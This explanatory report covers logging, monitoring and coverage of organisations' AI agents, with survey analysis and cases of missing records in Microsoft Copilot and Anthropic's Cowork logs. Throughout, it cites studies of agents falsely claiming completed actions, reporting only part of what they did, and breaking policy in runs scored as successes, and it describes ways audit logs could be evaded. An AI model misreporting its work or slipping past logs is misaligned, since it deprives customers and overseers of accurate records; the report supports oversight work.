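# Logging and monitoring requirements for an organisation's AI agents

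## What an agent's log records and what coverage means

Agent logging means keeping records of what AI agents do, and agent monitoring means reading those records to find mistakes, misuse and damage. An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a task over several steps by calling tools that read or change other systems. The tools are ordinary software, such as an order database, a payment service or a mail server. Each request to a tool is a tool call. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the initial request to the last action.

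An online shop, invented for this example, uses an agent for customer service. A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and asks for her money back. The agent reads the order, checks the shop's refund rule, issues a refund of €84 and emails the customer that the money is on its way. This is one run with four tool calls. The customer sees the email, and the shop's manager may see it too, but neither sees the payment provider's books, where the refund is recorded if it went through.

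### Why the final message is weak evidence

The agent could send the same email without having made the refund. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success and counts how often it happens in tau2-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. A program scores each run by comparing the final database with what it should contain, so the score does not depend on what the agent wrote. Across 9,876 runs by eight model families, 45 to 48% of the failures in the airline and retail tasks ended with the agent claiming to have completed an action. That is roughly one in ten of all airline and retail runs.

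In the telecoms tasks, the figure was only 3% of failures. This may be because the simulated customer there could check the state of things independently, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because the test has only one area where the customer could do so.

An agent that misreports a failure sometimes seems not to have learned of it. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25% of cases, and that the rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's reply declared the failure. But *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) made the failure visible every time, and its six models still claimed success in 22.8% of replies under an ordinary prompt. The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the prompt also affected the rate. In the first three models Zhu and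 colleagues tested, false claims reached 85% when the prompt forced a choice between answers and were close to zero when it was neutral. The tasks were also synthetic and mostly one step long, so the 22.8% figure does not estimate the rate in real use, but it does show that an agent can misreport a failure even when the tool declares it.

A true final message can mislead as well. Suppose the €84 did reach the customer, but the shop requires a member of staff to approve any refund above €50 and nobody did. The email is accurate and the customer is satisfied, but the agent broke the rule. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) looked for such cases in τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. Between 27% and 78% of the runs scored as successes contained a violation, such as a breach of policy or a false statement to the customer. GPT-5, one of the three models tested, also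 made most of the judgements about violations, so the exact range deserves some caution, but even 27% would matter to a shop that tracks only customer satisfaction.

### One run as a set of records

The invented refund run could leave these records, one for each tool call:

| Field | Read the order | Check the rule | Issue the refund | Write to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run and call identifier | 7741-a | 7741-b | 7741-c | 7741-d |
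| Agent identity | refund-agent-03 | refund-agent-03 | refund-agent-03 | refund-agent-03 |
| Acts for | customer 2207 | customer 2207 | customer 2207 | customer 2207 |
| Time, 3 March 2026 | 10:02:11 | 10:02:13 | 10:06:40 | 10:06:44 |
| Model version | M, 12 February release | M, 12 February release | M, 12 February release | M, 12 February release |
| Input | Customer's message | Message and order | Message, order and rule | Refund result |
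| Tool call with parameters | get_order (order 5519) | get_rule (kitchen goods) | refund (order 5519, €84, original card) | send_email (customer 2207, full text) |
| Result | Kettle, €84, delivered 20 February | 30 days; staff approval above €50 | Provider accepts refund R-310 | Mail server accepts message |
| Approval | None needed | None needed | M. Ortiz approves €84 for order 5519 at 10:06:31 | None needed |
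| Outcome | Order found | Refund allowed with approval | Provider's books show €84 paid | Message delivered |

Together, the four columns form a trace, which is the linked, ordered records of all the steps in one run. Every record repeats the agent, the customer and the model version because a working log mixes records from thousands of runs.

Each row is included because some question could not be answered without it. The agent's name and the customer's number show which of the shop's agents moved the money and at whose request. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), logs often make an agent's call on a user's behalf indistinguishable from the user's own action. A shop with that kind of log could not tell whether a customer changed her own delivery address or an agent changed it for her.

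The time shows whether Ortiz approved the refund before it went out or nine seconds after. Once the first error has surfaced, the model version helps investigators find other runs with the same cause. If wrong refunds begin on 12 February, the new release may be the cause. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) holds that auditors also need the versions of the policy and of the harness, the software that surrounds the model and carries out its tool calls. That seems right, because the shop can change its refund rule without changing the model.

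A log must include the agent's input to show what the agent had to go on when it acted, such as a customer's request for a replacement. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a Spotify task in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the additions a user wanted, abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility, and reported only the additions. Every statement in such a report can be true, so a reviewer will spot the omission only by comparing the report with the original request and the notice.

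The parameters record the amount, the order and the card. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that notes a database call but omits the query and the data returned. The paper classes the action as covered but not recoverable, because it counts towards the total but nobody can reconstruct it. Parameters can also reveal mismatches between what an agent writes and what it does. In one run in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent wrote in an email that a handbook was attached, but its tool call contained no attachment.

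The result is what the payment system returned to the agent, and it determines whether the agent had grounds for its email. The outcome is what the provider's books show afterwards, including whether the customer got her money. The two can differ because a provider can accept a refund at 10:06 and reject it overnight.

The approval row is the easiest to fill with a worthless record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that states that a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log holds a confirmation from the agent's own chat window, but the authorization server, the separate system that issues permissions, holds no grant for that recipient and attachment. The confirmation shows only that the interface logged an event under someone's account. The shop's record of Ortiz's approval is stronger evidence if it names the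 amount and the order and if a system other than the agent wrote it, though it still doesn't show what Ortiz understood when she clicked.

The identifiers tie each result to its call, but a repeated identifier can link a call to the wrong result. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) used 1,980 released runs from τ-bench, most of which repeat a call identifier. A labelling program that matched calls to results by identifier paired some completed actions with unrelated results, and the labels needed correcting before anyone could trust the scores.

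Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule is written so that a program can check it, but a field the check needs is missing throughout the log, compliance is undecidable, however many events the log contains. For example, checking the shop's rule on refunds above €50 requires the refund amounts, so a million refund records without them cannot show whether the agent followed the rule.

The four columns are also incomplete, because they contain only steps that worked. If the agent tried to refund €840, was blocked by a rule, and then refunded €84, a log of completed actions would show only the €84 refund. According to Nian and colleagues, current traces rarely represent retries, fallbacks, approvals and handovers between agents as distinct phases.

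Opinion is divided on whether to log the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working out its next step. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, a trade-press guide for security chiefs, lists model reasoning among the things to record. A trace can help explain a mistake, but it is poor evidence that an action happened. In Advani's data, Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest rate of false success, at 79% of its failures. Its long reasoning traces contained arguments for why the action should have worked, but no check of whether it had.

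The other choice concerns privacy, because a full record of inputs and parameters also stores customers' data. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests storing hashes, fixed-length fingerprints computed from the data, instead of the raw content. An investigator can use a hash to confirm a value she already has from elsewhere, but she cannot read the value from the hash. Hashing may suit the text of an email but would be inconvenient for a refund amount.

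### Telemetry, audit logs, monitors and output review

Records of the same run can support several kinds of oversight, and a firm that has one kind may mistakenly believe it has the others. Operational telemetry measures speed, errors and cost. For the refund run, it might show four tool calls, no errors, about four and a half minutes and a few cents of model use. These numbers could all be the same if the agent had refunded the wrong customer.

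An audit log is a protected, time-stamped record of who or what took each action, kept so that others can check it later. It differs from telemetry in its protection and in its fields, which must include the action's parameters and approval. Nian and colleagues grade the protection in levels, from none to append-only logs, then logs that link each entry to the previous one by a hash, and finally signed logs that outsiders can verify.

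By itself, neither kind of record controls what an agent does. In *Traccia*, Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) distinguish observability, which is descriptive, from governance, which is prescriptive. Most of them work for the company behind the monitoring product that their paper presents, so they have an interest in the distinction, but it holds, because even a perfect log of an unapproved refund does not prevent the refund.

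An agent's log needs a monitor, which is a person, rule or model that checks the records and raises alerts during the run or afterwards. In the shop, a rule could hold back any refund above €50 that lacks an approval. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes monitors that compare an agent's behaviour with a learned baseline instead of applying a fixed rule. Such a monitor would raise an alert if an agent that normally makes 20 refunds a night suddenly made 300, even if each refund were within the rules.

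Output review checks what an agent delivered, such as an answer, a document or a code change, but not the steps it took. A supervisor who reads the agent's email to a customer can catch a rude sentence or a wrong delivery date, but she can't tell whether the agent issued the refund, because the email would read the same either way.

These arrangements differ most in detection time, which is the time from a failure to the moment the responsible organisation learns of it. Suppose the provider rejects the refund on the night of 3 March. If a program compares the log with the provider's books every morning, the shop knows within hours. Without that check, the shop finds out when the customer complains, perhaps two weeks later, on 17 March. She might not complain until she reads a card statement in late April, by which time a shop that deletes its logs after 30 days would no longer have the entries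 for the refund.

### A real log: Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

The Azure SRE Agent investigates technical incidents in a customer's cloud systems and can act on them. Microsoft's documentation page *Audit Agent Actions* lists nine types of event that the agent writes to a store in the customer's own Azure account. The types are the agent's chat responses, calls to the AI model, tool calls, the start and end of sessions, routing decisions, handovers between agents, incident states, commands run on Azure, and a person's approval or rejection of a proposed action.

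A tool call produces two events, paired by a call identifier. The start event records the tool's name and arguments, and the end event adds the result. A start event without an end event suggests that the call broke off or a record was lost, neither of which would show up in a log of finished calls. All nine event types share a set of fields that includes the agent's name and identifier, the time, the conversation thread and a trace identifier. An operator can use the trace identifier to follow one request from the user's message through the tool calls to the response.

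This log is fairly complete when measured against the refund table, because it records tool calls with their parameters, results, times and approvals. Its incident events also record whether the agent was working autonomously or under review, which would be a useful addition to the invented shop's log. The log contains telemetry as well as audit material, since its events for model calls mainly record the model's name and the number of tokens, the units of text by which providers charge.

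Some rows are harder to fill. The shared fields identify the agent but not any person it acts for. Microsoft lists the fields for tool, model and incident events but not for approvals, so a buyer would have to inspect real entries to learn whether an approval entry specifies the exact action it covers. Changes to the agent itself, such as its deletion, go to a separate Azure log. All this is the vendor's account of how its product should behave, not a test of whether every event reaches the log.

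### Coverage by agents, by runs and by actions

Coverage is the share of an organisation's agents, runs or actions that it records and reviews to the required standard. A good log format does little for a firm if most of its agents don't use it, and gaps at each stage of logging and review compound. In an invented example, a firm has 40 agents. Its agent inventory (a list of agents with each one's owner, permissions and log location) contains 32 of them. Of those, 24 send logs. Of the 24, 18 log their tool calls with parameters, and a person or program reviews the logs of 9 of those 18.

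| Agents that | Number | Share of the row above | Share of all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| exist | 40 | | 100% |
| are in the inventory | 32 | 80% | 80% |
| also send logs | 24 | 75% | 60% |
| also log tool calls with parameters | 18 | 75% | 45% |
| also have a reviewer | 9 | 50% | 22.5% |

Effective coverage is 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.225, or 22.5%, though no single step looks disastrous. A manager could truthfully say that four-fifths of the agents are in the inventory and that three-quarters of those send logs, and leave the impression that the firm monitors most of its agents.

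The arithmetic also helps in deciding what to repair. Assigning reviewers to all 18 well-logged agents would double effective coverage to 45%. More reviewers would not raise it further, because the remaining agents provide too little to review. Adding the eight missing agents to the inventory would not raise coverage until they also sent usable logs and somebody read them.

These figures count every agent equally, although agents differ in how much they do and how much harm they can cause. Suppose the 40 agents complete 10,000 runs a week, and the nine with reviewers answer questions about opening hours and deliveries and account for 6,000 of those runs. If reviewers check all 6,000, coverage by runs is 60%. Coverage by actions counts only actions that change something, such as refunds, cancellations and deletions. If the firm's agents perform 5,000 of these a week and the nine reviewed agents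 perform 500, coverage by actions is 10%. The firm could therefore correctly report coverage of 22.5% by agents, 60% by runs or 10% by actions. If reviewers open only one in ten of the 6,000 runs, coverage by runs drops to 6%, while coverage by agents stays at 22.5%. Coverage by actions is probably the most useful measure for a firm worried about damage, but it is also the hardest to obtain.

Coverage is hard to measure because an agent's own log can't show how many actions the agent took. A log that holds 480 refunds doesn't establish that there were only 480. Zhao and colleagues show formally that no check which reads only the records of the agent and the team that runs it can establish that those records are complete, since leaving out an action doesn't change the rest of the records. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because they protect only the entries that exist. Zhao and colleagues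 cite an experiment in which other researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28.

It helps to have a second record that the agent does not write, which for refunds is the payment provider's list. If the provider shows 500 refunds from the agent's account and the log holds 480, either 20 are missing from the log or somebody else used the account, a possibility that Zhao and colleagues leave open in their example. The comparison has to run in both directions, because a refund in the log that the provider does not list is the false success described at the beginning.

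The number of agents needs an outside source for the same reason. The example assumes that the invented firm has 40 agents, but a real firm would have to work out the figure from the accounts in its identity system, the keys its payment provider has issued and the bills from its model suppliers. If the invented firm used its inventory of 32 agents as the total, it would report coverage of 9 out of 32, or 28%, and the eight agents it had forgotten would not appear as a gap.

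## Surveys of how many agents companies monitor

The invented firm's coverage was easy to calculate because someone had counted its agents. Most published figures for real firms come from surveys in which managers and engineers estimate the numbers, and companies that sell monitoring or security software usually pay for these surveys.

Three surveys from 2026 deal most directly with monitoring. Cisco, the network company that owns the monitoring software maker Splunk, published *Splunk State of Observability 2026* (2026). Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, announced its results in February and described its method in a March release, *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026). *New Monte Carlo Research* (Sekuj, 2026) presents a survey by Monte Carlo, which sells tools for tracing faults in data and AI systems.

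| | Cisco | Gravitee | Sekuj |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff, from practitioners to executives | 750 technology executives and heads of platform teams | 260 engineers, architects and managers |
| Where they work | Ten countries, 16 industries | US (500) and UK (250), firms with 250 or more employees | Organisations with 1,000 or more employees |
| Fieldwork | February to March 2026 | December 2025 | 2026 |
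| What the answers describe | The respondent's organisation | The share of the firm's agents | The respondent's systems and organisation |

Only Gravitee asked anything close to what share of a company's agents is monitored. Cisco's survey is mostly about costs, the quality of agents' work and cooperation between teams, but it also covers who is responsible for monitoring. *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) reports that 38% of Cisco's respondents said their organisation had no clearly defined ownership and accountability for monitoring AI. For 42%, the main difficulty in observing AI was that a different team was responsible for it. That difficulty can arise even where ownership is clear. For example, if the security department holds the agents' logs, an engineer knows whom to ask but may still be unable to read them.

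Some of the survey's answers are hard to reconcile. Cisco reports that 56% of respondents could not measure things such as the quality of a model's responses, while 58% said they were effective at detecting hallucinations, which are answers the model invents. If both questions went to everyone, at least 14% claimed to detect invented answers without being able to measure response quality. They may have another way of detecting them, but it seems more likely that they overstated how effective they were.

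The Monte Carlo survey comes closest to measuring whether a firm could reconstruct a run. Only 47% of the builders surveyed (engineers and architects) said their systems were easy to trace from end to end when something goes wrong. Most of the others piece together several tools and logs or spend a lot of manual effort. Builders were also more likely to learn of a fault from a customer's complaint (52%) or from manual engineering work (42%) than from any automated detection. In the kettle example, relying on a complaint instead of a check delays discovery from the next morning to two weeks later.

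### Whether 47% of agents have monitoring or lack it

Gravitee's February announcement describes 47% of agents as "not actively monitored and not secured". CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026) covers the same survey but gives the average share without monitoring and security as 53%. *52% of your enterprise AI agents are running without a security log*, a blog post by t49qnsx7qt-kpanks (2026), gives 47.1% as the share that firms do monitor or secure. That leaves 52.9% without either, which matches CSO Online's figure and contradicts the announcement.

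The March release lists the share of "unmonitored" agents in five sectors: 42.41% in healthcare, 45.98% in travel and transport, 47.21% in financial services, 49.03% in telecommunications and 50.10% in manufacturing. Their simple average is 46.9%, close to the 47.1% given for the whole sample, so the sector figures probably measure the same variable. If that variable is the share of agents with monitoring, Gravitee's press office mislabelled it twice. If it is the share without monitoring, CSO Online and the blogger both reported it the wrong way round.

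A mistake by Gravitee seems more likely. CSO Online also gives the average number of agents per firm and the calculation behind the national total, neither of which is in the announcement, so its reporter evidently had more of the results. Firms therefore probably monitor about 47% of their agents and leave about 53% unmonitored. This is an inference, because neither press release includes the survey question.

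An agent that logs every action but runs on a shared password is monitored but not secured. The announcement's phrase covers only agents that lack both protections, while CSO Online's can also include agents that lack only one. The two figures could both be correct if 47% of agents had both protections, 47% had neither and 6% had exactly one, but that would be a coincidence. A question that combines monitoring with security can't isolate the share of agents that are monitored.

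Gravitee's estimate that 1.5 million agents are at risk of "going rogue" is weaker still, because it applies a percentage averaged over firms to a total number of agents. According to CSO Online, Gravitee multiplied an average of 36.9 agents per firm by 85,250 firms (77,000 in the US and 8,250 in the UK) to get about 3.1 million agents, then described roughly half of them as at risk. The percentage gives a firm with ten agents the same weight as a firm with 190. If the small firm monitors nine of its ten agents and the large one monitors 19 of its 190, the average share is 50%, but only 28 of the 200 agents, or 14%, are monitored.

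Survey details can also change when other publications repeat them. VentureBeat gives Gravitee's sample as 919 people, but Gravitee's own method statement gives 750. Digitalisation World's *The role of observability in the evolution of agentic AI* reports that a survey by Dynatrace, another monitoring company, had 919 respondents, so VentureBeat may have confused the two surveys. Its claim that only 21% have "runtime visibility" into their agents may also be unreliable.

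### Why some agents escape monitoring

A firm can't log the activity of an agent it doesn't know about, so it needs an inventory of its agents before any other measure. *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a survey by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance that was commissioned by the identity-software company Strata, found that only 21% of organisations kept a real-time inventory. Another 32% kept records that were not real-time, 32% planned to build an inventory within a year, and 8% had none. Records updated every quarter will miss agents set up since the last update.

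Another survey by the same body suggests that firms overrate their knowledge of their agents. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) asked 418 IT and security professionals, and 68% reported high confidence in their visibility into agents. Yet 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, half of them more than once, so at least 50% of respondents were confident despite having found unknown agents. The Alliance treats this as a contradiction, but it may not be one, because a firm that searches for agents will find some and may then have good reason for confidence. The 18% that found none probably include firms that never looked.

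Surveys have measured the gaps in companies' inventories of agents, but the explanations come mostly from practitioners. In TechTarget's *The AI agent governance gap*, David Baum, who heads an AI governance company called Roval, argues that agents don't fit the categories IT departments use for their inventories. An agent is not a server with its own address, and one that runs as a scheduled function inside a rented software platform will not appear in the configuration management database, where an IT department lists its equipment and programs. Baum sells a remedy for this problem, but his explanation is plausible.

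Bought software adds agents that nobody in the firm chose to deploy. Baum asserts that one application may contain three, five or ten AI features that each behave as an independent agent, and that vendors switch many of them on by default. The Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 professionals supports the general point, with 40% naming rented software with built-in automation among the places where unknown agents most commonly emerge. Even when the firm finds such an agent, the vendor determines how complete its log is.

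A company's own teams are at least as large a source of unknown agents. In the same survey, 51% of respondents named internal automation and scripting, 47% named platforms for building custom assistants and plugins, and 40% named workflows that developers had created. Manish Jain of Info-Tech Research Group, a research and advisory firm, told CSO Online that such agents often come from approved tools and informal experiments, and that they bypass IT scrutiny until something breaks. A ban on unapproved software would therefore be a poor remedy, because the company may have approved the software without knowing about the agent.

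The inventory gets worse over time when nobody switches off old agents. Baum describes developers who build an agent that does real work, then change jobs and leave it running. He gives no figures, but only 21% of the Cloud Security Alliance respondents had a formal process for retiring agents, so the problem is probably common.

When agents share credentials, a firm may have records of their activity but still be unable to tell which agent each record belongs to. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), which the identity-software company Aembit produced with the Cloud Security Alliance, reports that 43% of organisations run agents on shared service accounts and 31% let them work under a human user's identity. Only 36% give an agent a dedicated identity, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*, and many organisations use several of these methods.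 As a result, 68% could not clearly distinguish an agent's activity from a person's.

If the shop's agents and staff share one account for issuing refunds, the shop can't reliably check the agents' log against the payment provider's list. When a refund is on the list but not in the log, the shop can't tell whether an agent failed to log it or a colleague issued it by hand.

Someone has to read an agent's log, even if the log is complete. Apart from Cisco's 38%, the evidence on ownership comes from Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). Zenity, which sells agent security, commissioned the survey of 445 professionals. Only 15% of them said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner, while 34% put the share between 26% and 50%. Responsibility for access is also scattered, with the security team leading it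 in only 28% of the organisations that Aembit describes.

Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that gets stuck in a loop and calls an internal system thousands of times a minute. The engineers see a performance fault, while the security team sees what looks like an attack. Each team has part of the record, and unless one of them owns the agent, neither may think to stop it. The tools don't always help, since about half of the Splunk respondents said theirs were not built to monitor AI.

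Sekuj reports that where the engineering team alone was accountable for failures, 63% of builders had discovered unauthorised access by an agent, against 39% where engineers and leaders shared accountability. The shares expecting to need to rebuild systems were 70% and 22% respectively. Firms that share accountability may be more careful in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that sharing it prevents these problems. The announcement also gives the same figures, 63% and 70%, for builders who deployed agents too fast. Without the size of either group, a reader can't tell whether the groups overlap heavily or someone copied the figures across.

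In the Monte Carlo survey, 64% of respondents said that their organisation had deployed agents faster than its teams felt fully prepared to support, as did 75% of software developers and engineers. These figures are opinions, and few engineers would claim to be "fully prepared" to support any system. More concretely, only 46% of builders reported documented and agreed criteria for deciding when an agent is ready for real use. Without such criteria, no step in the launch requires a team to connect the log before the agent starts work. Cost may also discourage teams, since 57% of Cisco's respondents said that telemetry cost more than the infrastructure it monitored.

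### How far to trust the figures

The sponsors have an interest in the surveys finding a large gap. Zenity and Token Security, which paid for the survey of 418 professionals, also helped write the questionnaires, although the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. The sponsors' involvement affects which questions get asked and which answers make the headline, though it doesn't make the results false.

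The respondents' own bias probably runs the other way, because Gravitee surveyed mainly executives, who may have overstated how many agents their firms monitor. In the Monte Carlo survey, senior leaders reported the highest confidence in their visibility, yet half of them had discovered an agent using data or systems they didn't know about. Leaders were also more likely than builders to say agreed criteria for readiness existed (58% to 46%). David Shipley, who heads a security-training company, told CSO Online that the true share of unmonitored agents must be above 53%. He offered no data, but the difference between leaders and builders is consistent with his claim.

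Respondents whose organisations have no inventory of agents also have to rely on memory. They need to know how many agents there are to say what percentage is monitored, and about 40% of the organisations in the Strata survey had no inventory. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), from another seller of identity software, found that fewer than half of more than 300 security chiefs and executives could confidently say where their agents were, what they could access or what they were authorised to do. If respondents forget agents that nobody monitors, they undercount the total and overstate the percentage monitored.

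The most serious weakness is that "monitored" can mean very different things. The invented firm could truthfully say it monitors 60%, 45% or 22.5% of its agents, depending on whether it counts those that send logs, those that log their tool calls with parameters, or those with a reviewer. Gravitee's 47% falls within that range, so it could describe firms that read the logs of about half their agents or firms that only collect those logs.

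Sampling error is small by comparison. For a simple random sample, the margin of error would be about two percentage points either way for Cisco's 38%, and at least six for Monte Carlo's 47%, which covers only the builders among its 260 respondents. Gravitee's ranking of sectors is unreliable because telecommunications and manufacturing differ by only about one point.

Incomplete inventories and unclear ownership were common in all the surveys, despite their different sponsors, respondents and questions. The executives Gravitee polled said that around half of their agents were monitored, even though they had reason to look competent. A firm that has never checked should therefore assume that its coverage is well short of complete. The surveys can't establish how many unmonitored agents exist in a country. They also can't show whether coverage is improving, because each was conducted once,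 with different questions.

Data collected directly from systems do not depend on respondents' memory. *2026 State of AI Security* (Woo, 2026) uses telemetry from more than 1,200 organisations in the second quarter of 2026, covering agent deployments, AI services and model endpoints on the three largest cloud platforms. The data come from a product sold by Woo's employer, Orca Security, so they describe its users and not firms in general. Such a scan is useful for checking an inventory because it can find agents that a manager has forgotten. To measure monitoring coverage, someone would still have to find each agent's log and establish who last read it.

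## Missing records in vendors' own logs: Microsoft Copilot and Claude Cowork

A firm can miss a rented agent's actions because the vendor's software never logged them, even if the firm lists the agent in its inventory, collects the log and assigns a reviewer. The firm's coverage figures won't show the gap if the firm took its list of logged actions from the vendor's documentation.

In 2025, two Microsoft products failed to write records that customers had reason to expect. In 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Cowork, an agent that its central logs did not yet cover, and told customers about the gap. An undocumented gap is harder to find, but a documented one is also harmful if staff start using the agent before anyone has read about it.

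### Four missing events in Copilot Studio

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building custom agents. Microsoft lists the administrative actions that should appear in a customer's audit log and says this logging is on by default. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a test of whether the listed actions are logged. Datadog sells alerts for Copilot Studio, so it benefits from publicity about the gaps, but Microsoft reproduced the original problem.

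Researchers at Datadog were studying a phishing technique when they noticed that some changes to an agent's settings left no entry in the log. To test this, they created a new agent, changed its authentication and logging settings, published it and shared it. After 30 minutes, the log held only two types of entry related to Copilot Studio, one for the agent's creation and one for calls to the platform's API. They waited 24 hours in case other entries were slow to arrive, then compared the log with Microsoft's list and found that four types of event were missing.

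| Missing event | What the unrecorded change could do |
|---|---|
| Authentication update | Let people use the agent without signing in |
| Application Insights update | Switch off the separate log that holds the agent's conversations |
| Sharing | Give the agent to unintended users inside the company |
| Publication | Put a changed version of the agent into use |

Together, these omissions meant that someone with editing rights could have opened an agent to the public and stopped recording its conversations without either change appearing in the audit log. Microsoft's own event for Copilot conversations would not have recorded those with anonymous users, because it requires a signed-in user. Datadog presents this scenario as a possibility and reports no case of it.

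The repair took several attempts:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 August 2025 | Datadog identifies the gaps |
| 2 September | Datadog reports them to Microsoft |
| 15 September | Microsoft confirms that it can reproduce the problem |
| 23 September | Microsoft rates its severity as "Important" |
| 15 October | Datadog confirms that all four events now reach the log |
| 13 November | Datadog reports that two of the four are missing again |
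| 16 December | Microsoft says a further fix is in development, due by 15 January |
| 16 January 2026 | Datadog finds that one of the two events arrives some of the time |
| 2 March | Microsoft says its engineers cannot reproduce the problem |
| 10 March | Datadog publishes its findings, with two events still unreliable |

The two events that disappeared again are the ones that record changes to authentication and to conversation logging, arguably the most important of the four. Both had worked in Datadog's test 29 days earlier, but when the researchers repeated the procedure, the events arrived occasionally or not at all.

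The recurrence Datadog reported was probably real, even though Microsoft couldn't reproduce the problem in March. An intermittent fault can depend on differences between customers' environments, and Microsoft had said in December that it was working on a fix. The cause and extent of the recurrence are unknown. Datadog gives no failure rate, so a customer can't tell whether the log lost one such event in two or one in twenty.

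It is also unclear when the original gap began. Datadog's summary dates it from "at least" 29 August, when the researchers found it. If an agent leaked data in July 2025, an investigator should therefore not conclude that nobody changed the settings just because the log shows no change. Datadog suggests looking for sign-ins to Copilot Studio instead, which can show who was working with agents at the time but not what they changed.

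Alerts that depend on the missing events can also fail. Datadog recommends searching for changes to authentication and conversation logging. It describes both events as logging correctly in that passage, but says in its summary that they are still unreliable. If a firm sets an alert on one of these events and the event isn't logged, the firm will receive no alert, just as if nobody had changed anything.

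Datadog's timeline also mentions a fifth event. In November, Microsoft replied that this event was logging as intended and updated the documentation to match. The original documentation may have been wrong, but a customer who had relied on it had one record fewer than expected, and anyone who later compared the log with the new documentation would not notice.

The list of documented events also grows. Microsoft (2025) told administrators that it would start logging when Copilot agents in Microsoft 365 are published, deployed, updated or removed. The rollout was due to begin in late October 2025 and finish by mid-November. During a staged rollout, two customers could run the same test on the same day and get different results even if neither log is defective.

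### File reads missing from the Microsoft 365 Copilot log

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. When it summarises a file for an employee, the audit log should show that it read the file on the employee's behalf. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* describes how an employee of the security-training company discovered by chance, on 4 July 2025, that some reads left no entry. He was trying to generate log entries to test a feature the company was developing.

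Further tests showed that a user could also cause the omission deliberately. Microsoft fixed the defect on 17 August and rated it "important", as Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion* also reports. According to Pistachio, Zenity's chief technology officer had found and disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

Microsoft told Pistachio on 14 August that it had no plans to disclose the defect. heise online's article *AI assistant* reports that the company did not inform the affected customers or the public. Microsoft also declined to issue a CVE, the public identifier that security teams use to track software flaws. At first, it explained that customers had nothing to install because the fix would reach Copilot automatically.

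That reasoning works for many flaws but poorly for a defect in a log. Customers may have nothing to install, but they still need to know which months of records are unreliable. Suppose that in September 2025 a firm investigated a leak and found no record of Copilot reading the leaked file in June. Without a notice from Microsoft, the investigator could reasonably have ruled Copilot out, possibly wrongly.

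Pistachio goes further, claiming that the log of any organisation with Copilot licences was "probably wrong". This is plausible because the flaw was discovered by accident, but Pistachio doesn't estimate how many reads went unrecorded, and it sells security products. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, adds little evidence because its summary is AI-generated.

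A reviewer could also overlook reads that Copilot did log. Pistachio explains that these appear as Copilot interactions rather than ordinary file-access events, because the employee did not open the file herself. A search limited to file-access events would miss them.

### Cowork before August 2026

Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. It can read and edit files on a user's computer and use connected services. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, a preview for individual subscribers began on 12 January 2026, and the desktop version became generally available on 9 April. A web and mobile version followed on 7 July.

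Anthropic offers business customers several central records of how their staff use its Claude models. Audit logs record events such as administrative changes, and Anthropic's *Access audit logs* explains that they contain identifiers for chats and projects but not their titles or content. The Compliance API lets a customer's own programs fetch both events and content. A data export is a bulk copy of the organisation's data.

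Cowork activity appeared in none of them, according to Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* as it stood on 27 March 2026. Conversation histories were stored on users' computers, where administrators could not manage or export them centrally. Anthropic told organisations that needed an audit trail not to enable Cowork for regulated workloads.

Anthropic had switched Cowork on by default for organisations, so customers had to know about this advice to follow it. A single switch also controlled access for everyone in an organisation, so a bank that wanted to keep Cowork away from its payments team had to turn it off for the whole bank or ask Anthropic for an exception. The general release in April added role-based controls on the Enterprise plan, which made it easier to block Cowork for only some staff.

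It did not bring the missing records. eva's *Anthropic's own docs say don't use Cowork for regulated workloads* (2026), a legal-technology digest, reported on 17 May that the exclusion was still in Anthropic's documentation. The digest is a weak source, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic adds 28 security and compliance integrations for Claude* (2026), published eight days later, is consistent with it. The article describes the content available through the Compliance API as chats, uploaded files and projects, and does not mention Cowork sessions.

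The new integrations may have made the gap easier to miss. A security team that connected one of the 28 products in May would have seen Claude conversations in its usual dashboard, and could easily have assumed that these included Cowork's work on employees' laptops.

### Which surfaces the Compliance API covers

On 11 August 2026, four months after Cowork's general release, Anthropic announced that the Compliance API now covered Cowork and Claude Code, its programming agent. The coverage was a beta for Enterprise plan customers and varied by surface, meaning the product or access route through which someone uses an agent. The table compares Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* with its *Retrieve session transcripts* as it stood in mid-November 2026.

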